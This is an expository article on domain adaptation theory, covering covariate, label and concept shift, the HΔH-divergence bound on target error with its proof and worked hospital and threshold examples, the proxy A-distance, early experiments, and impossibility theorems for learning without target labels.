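# Domain adaptation bounds and the limits of learning under distribution shift

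## Training on one distribution and being judged on another

Domain adaptation deals with machine learning models that are trained on one kind of data and used on another. For example, a spam filter trained on many users' mail may be given to a new user whose mail is different, or a program that finds abnormalities in MRI scans may be used at a hospital with a different scanner. Researchers call this change distribution shift, because the training data and the new data follow different probability distributions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation* (2009), credit the first theoretical analysis of the problem to Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2007. Theorists have since tried to bound a model's error on the new data and to find out when no useful bound can exist.

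### Predictors, losses and errors

Suppose a hospital wants to diagnose an infection automatically. An input x is the information about one patient, and a label y is the correct answer, 1 for infected and 0 for healthy. A predictor h is a function that turns inputs into labels. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. This theory usually uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the probability of a mistake. The learner (the training procedure) picks its predictor from a fixed collection, the hypothesis class H, which might contain every possible cut-off on one blood measurement or every neural network of a given shape.

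Let S be the source distribution, which supplies the labelled training data, and T the target distribution, on which the model is judged. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), describe each domain by a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function f, which may take fractional values where the same input sometimes goes with one label and sometimes with the other. The source error of a predictor is then

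ε_S(h) = E_{x∼S} |h(x) − f_S(x)|,

and the target error ε_T(h) is the same expression with T in place of S. The learner wants ε_T(h) to be small. What it can compute is the training error, the average loss over its m labelled examples from S.

### The ordinary guarantee and the step that fails

If S and T are the same distribution, a low training error is good evidence of a low error in use, as long as H is not too rich for the amount of data. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some predictor in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for cut-offs on a line that always put the 1s on the same side, 2 for intervals on a line and 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in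 the plane. It often equals the number of adjustable parameters, though Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), give a class of sine waves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

In the version that Redko, Morvant and colleagues give in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every predictor in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

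true error ≤ training error + √( (4/m) · ( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

Apart from the logarithm, the second term is of order √(d/m). For d = 10, 100,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the full term is about 0.067, so a predictor with a training error of 3% has a true error below 10%, at 95% confidence. A finer analysis removes the logarithm that grows with m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the result as the sample size needed to bring the gap below ε for the whole class. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough, and is also necessary up to a constant factor.

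The proof starts with a single fixed predictor. Its loss on each training example is a random number between 0 and 1, and the expected loss equals the true error because the example comes from the same distribution on which the predictor will be judged. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent bounded quantities, the probability that the training error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). But the learner chooses its predictor after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for every predictor in H at once. For a finite class, it is enough to add up the failure probabilities of the individual predictors. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the proof uses the fact that H can produce only about m^d different labellings of m points, far fewer than the 2^m possible.

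If h is used on patients from T instead, the expected training error is still ε_S(h), and nothing in the proof connects ε_S(h) with ε_T(h). Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but as Kouw and Loog explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), it only limits how far an average strays from its own expectation. More source data brings the training error closer to the source error but does not change the difference ε_T(h) − ε_S(h).

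That difference can be positive or negative. Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), construct cases in which a learner improves faster with source data than with the same amount of target data, for example when the source data come from a controlled laboratory and the target data from the noisy world outside. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) similarly proves that some classes of Boolean functions can be learned efficiently under a well-chosen training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same. In practice, shift usually hurts performance, and the theory concentrates on that case.

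### Three kinds of shift in one hospital

The amount of harm depends on what has changed. Suppose that 5% of the patients at hospital A have the infection, and that 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones have a fever. Then 13.5% of all patients at A have a fever, and about 30% of those are infected. The model's only input is whether the patient has a fever. Hospital B adopts the model and finds that 24% of its patients have one.

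Perhaps B runs a walk-in clinic that attracts feverish people, and a feverish patient there is exactly as likely to be infected as one at A. This is called covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given the input, p(y|x), stays the same.

Or perhaps an outbreak near B has infected 20% of B's patients. The infection still causes fever in 80% of cases, so p(x|y) is the same and only the label frequencies p(y) have changed. This is label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) treats it as the natural assumption for diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. Prevalence also changes for more ordinary reasons. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and evolving clinical practice.

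Third, B might record anyone with a positive rapid test as "infected", whereas A required a laboratory culture. The same patient could then get different labels at A and B. This is concept shift, a change in the rule that maps inputs to labels, and the fever rate at B doesn't indicate how large the shift is.

The table gives the error of two predictors under each account. One predicts that every patient is healthy, and the other predicts infection whenever a patient has a fever.

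| | Always "healthy" | "Infected" if fever |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Hospital B, covariate shift | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| Hospital B, label shift | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Hospital B, concept shift | anything from 0 to 100% | anything from 0 to 100% |

A learner trained at A would call everyone healthy. At B, that remains the better of the two choices under covariate shift but becomes the worse one under label shift, even though the unlabelled patients look identical in both cases. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

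These categories can overlap, and they may not cover every shift. In the outbreak, the probability of infection given fever rises from 30% to 67%, so the labelling rule, as defined, has changed as well. Label shift is still worth naming separately because the whole change comes from the class frequencies, which a learner may be able to estimate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can also hold together when the input determines the label with certainty. Some writers, including Kouw and Loog, reserve "concept shift" for cases in which the input distribution stays the same. Switching to a new MRI scanner may fit none of the three categories, since it can change both which images occur and what a given brightness means.

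### Density ratio, support and total variation

One of the basic quantities the theory uses to describe how far apart two distributions are is the density ratio, or importance weight, which is an input's probability density under T divided by its density under S. At the two hospitals it is 0.24/0.135, about 1.78, for fever and 0.76/0.865, about 0.88, for no fever. Under covariate shift, multiplying each mistake at A by the weight of its input and adding the results converts A's error into the other hospital's, so the 5.0% in the table becomes 8.0%.

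The conversion needs overlapping support, where the support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. If B treats children and A never did, the density ratio for a child is infinite, and no reweighting of adult records will help. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either, because it means only that children follow the same labelling rule at both hospitals, and A has no data on what that rule is for them. An impossibility proof in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) relies on the fact that wherever the target puts probability on unseen inputs, every labelling of those inputs is consistent with the assumptions.

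Learning can sometimes transfer even without overlap, however. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider source inputs on the surface of one sphere, target inputs on the surface of a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre, and a hypothesis class of predictors that divide space with a plane through that centre. The supports are disjoint, but each plane divides both spheres in the same way, so anything the learner finds out on one sphere applies fully to the other. The hypothesis class makes up for the missing data, and density ratios do not reflect this because they do not depend on the class.

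Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Between the inputs of the two hospitals, it is 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105. Like the density ratio, it does not depend on the hypothesis class, and it is 1 for the two spheres whichever class is used.

### What the learner may see of the target

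Theorems in this field differ in what they assume the learner knows about T, and Redko and colleagues sort the hardness results partly by this criterion.

A learner with no target data must choose a predictor before the shift happens. Every predictor will do badly on some possible target, so one has to decide which targets to rule out. Researchers often train on data from several domains, hoping that the differences among them resemble the difference between the training data and the target.

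More often the learner has unlabelled target inputs. A hospital with a new scanner has images from the first day, but radiologists need time to label them. Mansour and colleagues study this setting, and it remains standard. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), for instance, uses it. The question is whether comparing source and target inputs reveals enough about the target labels, which the learner cannot check. Under label shift it can reveal a great deal. If a share π of B's patients is infected, the share with fever must be 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), and setting this equal to the observed 0.24 gives π = 0.2, the outbreak's true prevalence. Under concept shift the same calculation would still give 0.2, but the result would be meaningless. Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data.

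Once a few target labels are available, Hoeffding's inequality applies to T directly. With 500 labelled patients from B, we can estimate the target error of any one predictor chosen before seeing those labels to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the shift. Choosing a predictor from a rich class takes far more labels than testing one, so the question becomes how to combine a small target sample with a large but less relevant source sample. Ben-David and colleagues study learners that minimise a weighted average of the two training errors. Hanneke and Kpotufe study how much each additional target label helps, given the source data available.

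### Reading the theorems

For every pair S and T that meets the stated assumptions, the error is at most the upper bound, though it may be far lower. A bound above 1 on an error rate is vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

A lower bound means that for every learner, some pair S and T within the assumptions makes the error at least a certain amount. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved one for learners with labelled samples from both distributions. For every such learner, some pair makes its target error exceed the best in H by more than a constant multiple of a certain rate, with probability at least (3 − 2√2)/8, or about 2%. This rate shrinks as either sample grows, so the theorem limits how fast anyone can learn without making learning impossible.

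An impossibility theorem shows that no sample size is enough for all the tasks that meet its assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove results of this type for every learner without target labels. For each learner there is a task on which it fails, though a different learner may do well on that same task. The listed assumptions alone therefore cannot justify confidence that a particular model will succeed at a particular hospital, but the theorem does not predict that it will fail there.

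Two differences in notation cause mistakes. Hanneke and Kpotufe write P for the source and Q for the target, while Mansour and colleagues do the opposite, so a density ratio copied from one paper to the other is inverted. Definitions of divergence also differ by a factor of 2. Ben-David and colleagues double the largest difference in probability, which would turn the 0.105 between the hospitals into 0.21. They do the same in their HΔH-divergence, which considers only the events on which two predictors in H disagree, and then halve that divergence in their bound on target error. Mansour and colleagues do neither. The two conventions give the same guarantee, but using one convention's divergence in the other's formula makes that term wrong by a factor of 2.

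## The basic bound: source error, divergence and joint error

Hoeffding's inequality does not connect ε_S(h) with ε_T(h), so a bound on target error needs another argument. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, supplied one. This is the analysis that Mansour and colleagues date to 2007. Most later work uses the corrected form that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010:

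ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ.

The inequality holds for every predictor h in the hypothesis class H. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH(S,T), measures how much the input distributions of S and T differ in ways that matter to predictors in H. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in H achieves. The theorem does not assume covariate shift or any other relation between the domains, but λ is large if their labelling rules conflict.

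### A cruder bound with total variation

A simpler bound comes from changing one thing at a time. The source error ε_S(h) is the error on source inputs with source labels. If we keep the source inputs but label them by the target's rule, the error rises by at most the average difference between the two labelling functions. If we then switch to target inputs, the probability that h makes a mistake changes by at most the total variation distance, because that distance limits the change in the probability of any event. Together,

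ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + TV(S,T) + E_{x∼S} |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|.

Making the changes in the opposite order gives the same bound with the last average taken over T, so the bound holds with whichever average is smaller. Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem with twice the total variation distance, but the derivation in *Lecture 2* (Feng and Tian, 2024) needs that distance only once.

In the example of the two hospitals under covariate shift, the labelling functions agree and the total variation distance is 0.105. The predictor that calls everyone healthy has an error of 5% at A, so the bound on its error at B is 15.5%. Its true error there is 8%.

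Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons for replacing this bound. One is that nobody can estimate total variation reliably from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose we draw 1,000 real numbers from S and 1,000 from T, where S and T are the same continuous distribution. The two samples almost certainly have no number in common. The set of source numbers then contains all of one sample and none of the other, so the total variation between the samples is as large as it can be.

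The other reason is that total variation includes events that have nothing to do with the predictors. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 equal strips, with S uniform on the odd-numbered strips and T uniform on the even-numbered ones. The total variation distance is 1, so the bound is vacuous. But if H contains only thresholds, predictors that output 1 for every input above some cut-off, then any two predictors in H disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs. The probabilities of any interval under S and T differ by at most 0.02, the probability of one strip, so the two domains are almost the same for a learner that uses thresholds.

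### Why the divergence uses disagreements

The HΔH-divergence keeps only the events that matter to H. Write ε_S(h,h′) for the probability under S that the predictors h and h′ give different outputs, and ε_T(h,h′) for the same probability under T. Half the divergence is the largest change in this probability that any pair of predictors shows:

½ d_HΔH(S,T) = max over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h,h′) − ε_T(h,h′)|.

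The symbol Δ stands for the symmetric difference of two sets, the points that belong to exactly one of them. If we represent each predictor by the set of inputs on which it outputs 1, the symmetric difference of two such sets is the region where the predictors disagree. These regions matter because a predictor makes a mistake when it disagrees with the true label. The true labelling function may not belong to H, but if some predictor in H is nearly right in both domains, the mistakes of any other predictor in H are approximately its disagreements with that one.

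The original theorem of 2006 used the H-divergence, which compares only the regions where a single predictor outputs 1, and this is too little for the bound to hold. Suppose each patient takes two rapid tests, and H contains one predictor that copies test 1 and one that copies test 2. At both hospitals half the patients are positive on each test, but the two tests always agree at A and always disagree at B. If test 1 is always right, the predictor that copies test 2 makes no mistakes at A and is wrong about every patient at B. Yet λ is 0, because copying test 1 works at both hospitals, and the H-divergence is 0, because each predictor outputs 1 half the time at both. The original theorem would therefore bound this predictor's error at B by 0, but the error is 1. The region where the two predictors disagree has probability 0 at A and 1 at B, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1 and the later theorem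 holds. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues made what they described as "a small correction" in 2007, replacing the H-divergence with the HΔH-divergence in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*.

### The proof in three steps

Let h* be the best joint predictor, the member of H for which ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) equals λ. The proof bounds the target error of h using the triangle inequality for classification errors. Wherever h differs from the true label, either h differs from h* or h* differs from the true label.

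Applied to the target domain, this gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h,h*).

When labels are 0 or 1, the inequality is loose only because of target inputs that h classifies correctly and h* does not. These inputs add to both terms on the right-hand side but not to h's target error.

The next step moves from the target to the source. By the definition of the divergence,

ε_T(h,h*) ≤ ε_S(h,h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T).

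This step can loosen the bound much more, because it replaces the actual change in how often h and h* disagree with the largest change for any pair in H. The actual change might be zero or negative while the divergence is large because of another pair of predictors that no learner would choose.

The last step is a second triangle inequality, this time in the source domain:

ε_S(h,h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

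The sum of the source errors of h and h* exceeds the probability that they disagree on a source input by twice the probability that both are wrong, because the two predictors agree when both are wrong. Substituting each inequality into the one before bounds the target error ε_T(h) by the sum of ε_S(h), half the divergence, and λ, which is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

The loss in the last step remains even without any shift. Suppose S and T are identical and the best predictor in H has an error of 5%. The divergence is 0 but λ is 10%, so the bound on that predictor's target error is 15%, while the total variation bound gives the true error of 5%. Feng and Tian point out this factor of 3. The newer bound is also looser for the hospitals under covariate shift if H contains the two predictors "always healthy" and "infected if fever". "Always healthy" is the best joint predictor,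 with errors of 5% and 8%, so λ is 13%. Half the divergence is 10.5%, the change in the share of patients with a fever. The bound for "always healthy" is therefore 28.5%, compared with 15.5% from total variation. The newer bound is better when total variation is large or unknown and some predictor in H is accurate in both domains. It can be worse when labels are noisy and the shift is mild.

The proof works with any member of H in place of h*, the best joint predictor. Feng and Tian use h_T, the best predictor for the target alone. If a learner minimises its training error on the source, its target error is then at most the lowest target error in H, plus 2ε_S(h_T), half the divergence, and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. In this form, the condition for success is that the best predictor for the target also does well on the source.

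### Thresholds on a line

For example, let the source inputs be uniform on [0, 1], the target inputs be uniform on [0.2, 1.2], and H be the class of thresholds. The two distributions agree between 0.2 and 1, but only the source has inputs below 0.2, and only the target has inputs above 1. The probability of each of these end intervals changes by 0.2, the most of any interval, so half the divergence is 0.2.

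| True threshold in S | True threshold in T | Predictor's threshold | ε_S(h) | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound | ε_T(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the true threshold is 0.5 in both domains, a predictor with threshold 0.55 errs on the inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, which have probability 0.05 under both distributions. The best joint predictor has zero error, so both triangle inequalities hold with equality. The bound still exceeds the target error by 0.2, all of which comes from the middle step of the proof. That step allows for the worst pair of thresholds, such as 1 and 1.2, but 0.5 and 0.55 disagree only in a region where S and T are the same.

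If the target's threshold moves to 0.8, inputs between 0.5 and 0.8 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Every predictor is wrong about each of these inputs in one domain or the other. Raising a predictor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 replaces target errors with source errors one for one, so the sum of the two error rates stays at 0.3, which is λ. A learner with perfect source data would choose a threshold of 0.5 and have a target error of 0.3, while the bound on that error is 0.5.

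In the last row, the bound holds with equality. The true threshold is 1, so every source input has the label 0, and a predictor with a threshold of 1.2 fits the source perfectly but mislabels every target input between 1 and 1.2. No amount of source data could distinguish the two thresholds, so no bound with a smaller divergence term could hold for all such problems.

Total variation is also 0.2 here, and the cruder bound gives the same value in all three rows. The HΔH-divergence improves on total variation only when S and T differ in ways that the predictors in H cannot detect, as with the alternating strips.

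### Estimating the divergence without labels

Whether two predictors disagree on an input depends only on their outputs, so we can estimate how often they disagree from unlabelled inputs. We draw m′ inputs from each domain, compute the share of each sample on which each pair of predictors disagrees, and take the largest difference between the two shares over all pairs. The argument that made training error reliable for a whole class at once also works for disagreements. Each disagreement region comes from a pair of predictors, so if single predictors can divide a sample in N ways, disagreement regions can divide it in at most N² ways, which doubles d in the formula.

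With d̂_HΔH for the divergence between the two samples, the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

A learner can measure its training error but not ε_S(h), and using the training error in place of ε_S(h) adds the sampling term from the ordinary guarantee. For d = 10, 100,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital and δ = 0.05, the new square-root term is about 0.20, three times the 0.067 of the ordinary guarantee. Part of the difference comes from the constant 4, which the lemma behind the bound would allow to be 2, because the bound uses only half the divergence.

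Richer hypothesis classes need more data before the terms in the formula become small. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, which have a VC dimension of 1,601, and had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled documents per domain. With 5,000 documents, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million documents from each domain. They acknowledged that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful values.

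There is also a computational problem, because searching all pairs of predictors is rarely feasible. A practical estimate comes from training a classifier to tell the domains apart. Mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, discard any labels, and train a classifier g to output 1 for target inputs and 0 for source inputs. Its error is

½ P_S(g = 1) + ½ P_T(g = 0) = ½ − ½ [ P_T(g = 1) − P_S(g = 1) ].

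The difference in brackets is therefore 1 − 2·error. It is the change between domains in the probability of one particular event, the one on which g outputs 1. Doubling it gives the proxy A-distance,

2(1 − 2·error),

which is 0 if the classifier does no better than a coin toss, 1.8 if it errs on 5% of inputs and 2 if it never errs. The name comes from Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, whose method for noticing when a stream of data has changed assumes only that the points arise independently. The A is the collection of events over which one takes the largest difference.

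The proxy usually comes out too low, which is a serious defect in a quantity meant for an upper bound, because a low proxy does not guarantee a low bound. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners minimise a smoother loss and may miss the event that best separates the domains. They also usually search H, while the exact formula given by Redko and colleagues requires a search over the disagreement regions of H. In the example with two rapid tests, neither test alone helps to tell the hospitals apart, so a search over H gives a proxy of 0. But a classifier that checks whether the two tests agree would separate the hospitals perfectly, so the true HΔH-divergence is 2.

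### The joint error

A learner without target labels can estimate every term in the bound except λ. In the hospital example, the source error of "always healthy" is 5% and half the divergence is 10.5% under both covariate shift and label shift. The learner cannot distinguish these two shifts from unlabelled data, but λ is 13% under covariate shift and 22.5% under label shift. Under label shift, the best joint predictor is "infected if fever", with errors of 10.5% and 12%. The bound is therefore 28.5% under covariate shift and 38% under label shift. Under concept shift, λ could be much higher still.

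One could estimate λ with target labels, but Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labels to do this accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Computing an upper limit on λ raises the same problem. Any one predictor's source and target errors add up to such a limit, but computing the sum requires measuring that predictor's target error, which is the quantity the bound is meant to estimate.

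In ordinary learning, a large training sample is enough to detect that no predictor in H fits the labelling rule, because every predictor then has a high training error. This check can fail in domain adaptation. Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006 that a labelling rule can match some predictor in H on source inputs and still be far from every such predictor on target inputs, in which case the training error is low but λ is high. They believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough, because the true rule is usually about equally simple in both domains. This is plausible for product reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a toaster, but it is an assumption about the task that cannot be tested with source labels.

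The value of λ also depends on the hypothesis class H. Adding predictors to H can only lower λ, because there are more candidates for the best joint predictor, and can only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs that might disagree. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe the two extremes. If H contains only the two constant predictors, the divergence is 0 for any S and T, but λ in the first row of the table would rise from 0 to 0.8. If H contains every possible predictor, the divergence measures total variation again, with the same drawbacks.

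The alternating strips show how sharply enlarging H can lower λ and raise the divergence. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 on the source strips and 0.8 on the target strips. If H contains only thresholds, λ is 0.3 and half the divergence is 0.02, so a threshold at 0.5 has a bound of 0.32 and a true target error of 0.3. If H also includes every predictor that outputs 1 on a union of up to 50 intervals, λ falls to 0, because some predictor in H matches the source's rule on odd strips and the target's rule on even ones. But half the divergence rises to 1, because another predictor outputs 1 on exactly the source strips and so disagrees with "always 0" on all of the source and none of the target. The bound is now at least 1, and therefore vacuous, for every predictor, including the threshold at 0.5, whose target error is still 0.3.

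Enlarging the class H does not always lower λ. In the second row of the table, source and target inputs share the region between 0.5 and 0.8 and have opposite labels there, so λ is 0.3 for any class that includes the thresholds. Label noise has a similar effect. Adding predictors to H lowers λ only when the conflicting labels belong to different inputs that the predictors already in H cannot separate.

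λ measures whether one fixed predictor can do well on both domains, so the source data can still be useful when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues mention the case where every target label is the opposite of the source label. A predictor trained on the source would fail badly on the target, so λ is large, but anyone who knew about the reversal could flip the outputs and do well. A small λ does not guarantee success. In the last row of the table, λ is 0, but the predictor still errs on a fifth of the target.

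### The early experiments

In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues compared the terms of their bound for three ways of representing a word in its context. The task was part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 tagged sentences, and the target was a collection of biomedical abstracts. They estimated the divergence using 500,000 untagged words from each domain. The first representation was the original set of about 3 million yes-or-no features. The second compressed those features to 200 numbers by a random projection. The third, structural correspondence learning, also produced 200 numbers, but these were derived from which features tend to occur alongside "pivot" features that are common in both domains.

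| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The proxy values mean that a linear classifier could tell financial from biomedical text with about 5% error using the original features, and about 44% or 45% using either compressed version. Random projection made the domains hard to distinguish but destroyed much of the information needed for tagging. Structural correspondence learning kept both the training loss and the divergence low and had the lowest target error, as the theory would suggest. Still, the original features came within four percentage points of that error despite a proxy close to the maximum of 2. Half of that proxy is 0.90, far above their actual target error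 of 25.3%. Three representations on one task are also thin evidence, and the comparison left out λ.

In 2007, Blitzer and colleagues studied how to tell positive Amazon product reviews (4 or 5 stars) from negative ones (1 or 2 stars), with clothing as the target domain. They measured distance between domains as 1 minus the average hinge loss of a linear domain classifier, so 0 means the domains are indistinguishable and 1 means they are perfectly separable with a margin. The distance to clothing was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. With 2,500 source reviews and 1,000 labelled clothing reviews, the more distant sources led to higher target errors.

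They also varied the weight on the target reviews in training. They predicted the best weight from a simplified bound that used a single constant for the complexity of H and omitted λ, which they assumed was small for this task. The weight that minimised this bound gave a low test error in every comparison. With DVDs as the source, the bound implied that anyone with more than 3,130 labelled clothing reviews should ignore the DVD reviews, however many there were. These results support using the simplified bound to choose a source and decide how much to rely on it, but they do not test the bound's numerical value, since the curves for the bound and the error matched only in shape.

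A later experiment on the same kind of data showed that the proxy can rise even when the target error falls. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, trained a neural network without labels to reconstruct corrupted reviews from all the product types, then trained linear sentiment classifiers on the features it learned. Averaged over pairs of four product types, the error on the target fell from 24.3% with the raw word features to 16.7%. To the researchers' surprise, the proxy A-distance rose, because the new features made it easier to recognise what kind of product a review was about.

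Glorot and colleagues suspected that the network had separated information about the product from information about the reviewer's opinion. To check, they trained classifiers that use as few features as possible, some to recognise product types and some to detect sentiment. The two groups shared far fewer features after the transformation than before it. A sentiment classifier can therefore ignore the features that differ most between domains. The HΔH-divergence still reflects those features because it takes the worst pair in H, and some pairs rely on them. The result is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but it means that a high proxy is weak evidence that a particular predictor will fail. It is also a reason for caution about methods that train features to make the proxy small.

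## Proofs that no learner can succeed without assumptions

More source data shrinks neither the divergence nor λ, so the basic bound can stay large however much data a learner collects. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David and colleagues showed that without target labels, no learner can guarantee a low target error unless the divergence and λ are both small or we assume something further about the task. A better proof of the bound or cleverer use of the unlabelled target inputs therefore can't remove the need for these conditions.

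### What it means for a condition to suffice

A learner here is any function that takes m labelled examples from S and n unlabelled inputs from T and returns a predictor. The predictor does not have to belong to H, and the learner may use unlimited computation. It succeeds on a task, for a given ε and δ, if with probability at least 1 − δ over the two samples

ε_T(output) ≤ min over h in H of ε_T(h) + ε.

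A condition suffices for domain adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every task that meets it. For each ε and δ, the same sample sizes m and n must work for all of these tasks. If the condition is that some quantity such as λ is small, how small it has to be may also depend on ε and δ.

A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for a learner to succeed. A learner that minimises its training error has a source error of at most λ plus a sampling term, so by the basic bound its target error is at most 2λ plus half the divergence plus the sampling term. The next question is whether assuming covariate shift, which the basic bound does not require, could replace one of the two conditions.

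### Covariate shift with a small divergence

Suppose 200 points on a line are numbered from left to right. S is uniform on the 100 odd-numbered points, which all have the label 0, and T is uniform on the 100 even-numbered points. H is the class of thresholds. As with the alternating strips, the probabilities of any interval under S and T are close. They differ by at most 0.01, the probability of one point, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.01.

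Suppose the target labels are all 1. Covariate shift holds, because no point occurs in both domains, but λ is 0.99. A cut-off just below point 200 gets every source point right and 99 of the 100 target points wrong. Lowering it to get another target point right also gets another source point wrong, so the sum of the two errors never falls below 0.99. The predictor "always 0" gets every source point right and every target point wrong. Its bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which equals its target error.

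Now suppose the target labels are all 0. Then λ is 0, and "always 0" is right everywhere.

The learner cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both it receives odd-numbered points with the label 0 and even-numbered points with no labels, and any given sample has the same probability in both. If its predictor outputs 1 on a fraction q of the target points, the target error is 1 − q when the target labels are all 1 and q when they are all 0. These errors add up to 1, so for every pair of samples the learner might receive, at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Therefore, for one of the two labellings, the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Larger samples do not help, since even a learner given S and the exact distribution of target inputs could not determine which labelling is correct.

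The general theorem covers any class H whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source S and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and all m and n, some labelling function has these properties:

- d_HΔH(S,T) ≤ ε.
- Covariate shift holds.
- With probability at least 1/2, the learner's target error is at least 1/2.

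The two input distributions are the same for every learner, and only the labelling function changes. Guessing each label by tossing a coin also gives an error of about 1/2, so no learner has a much better guarantee here than guessing.

### Covariate shift with a small joint error

Requiring λ to be small instead rules out the case with λ = 0.99, but the divergence can now be large. Suppose hospital A treats only patients under 60, none of whom has the infection, and hospital B treats only patients over 60. Each predictor in H predicts infection for everyone above some age. If nobody at B is infected, "always healthy" is correct at both hospitals. If everybody at B is infected, a cut-off at 60 is correct at both. In both cases λ is 0, covariate shift holds and the learner receives the same data. As before, any predictor's errors at B under the two labellings add up to 1.

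For this theorem, Ben David and colleagues require that, on some set of inputs, the regions where predictors in H output 1 are nested, with more than two distinct regions. Thresholds satisfy this, and the theorem also applies to linear classifiers. For every ε > 0, the theorem again gives a labelled source and a distribution of target inputs. For any learner and any m and n, some labelling function then satisfies covariate shift with λ ≤ ε and makes the learner's target error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

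So covariate shift cannot replace either of the other conditions, and it is redundant when both hold.

In both constructions the source never produces the target inputs, and many researchers add an assumption that rules this out. Ben David and colleagues answer that the source could give those inputs a tiny probability without changing the outcome. If each source example had a one-in-a-million chance of being a target input, a learner with 100,000 source examples would see no target inputs about 90% of the time. A large enough sample would probably include some. But a guarantee must hold for a sample size chosen before we know the task, and for any fixed size there are tasks where the probability is so small that the sample will probably include none.

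### Reweighting the source can help or harm

A learner with unlabelled target inputs can give more weight to the source examples that resemble them and then minimise the weighted training error. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing the weights that minimise the divergence between the weighted sample and the target sample. Ben David and colleagues constructed two tasks, their Examples 7 and 8, in which this reweighting has opposite effects. The version here mirrors theirs, so that thresholds still output 1 above the cut-off, and sets their small parameter to 0.1.

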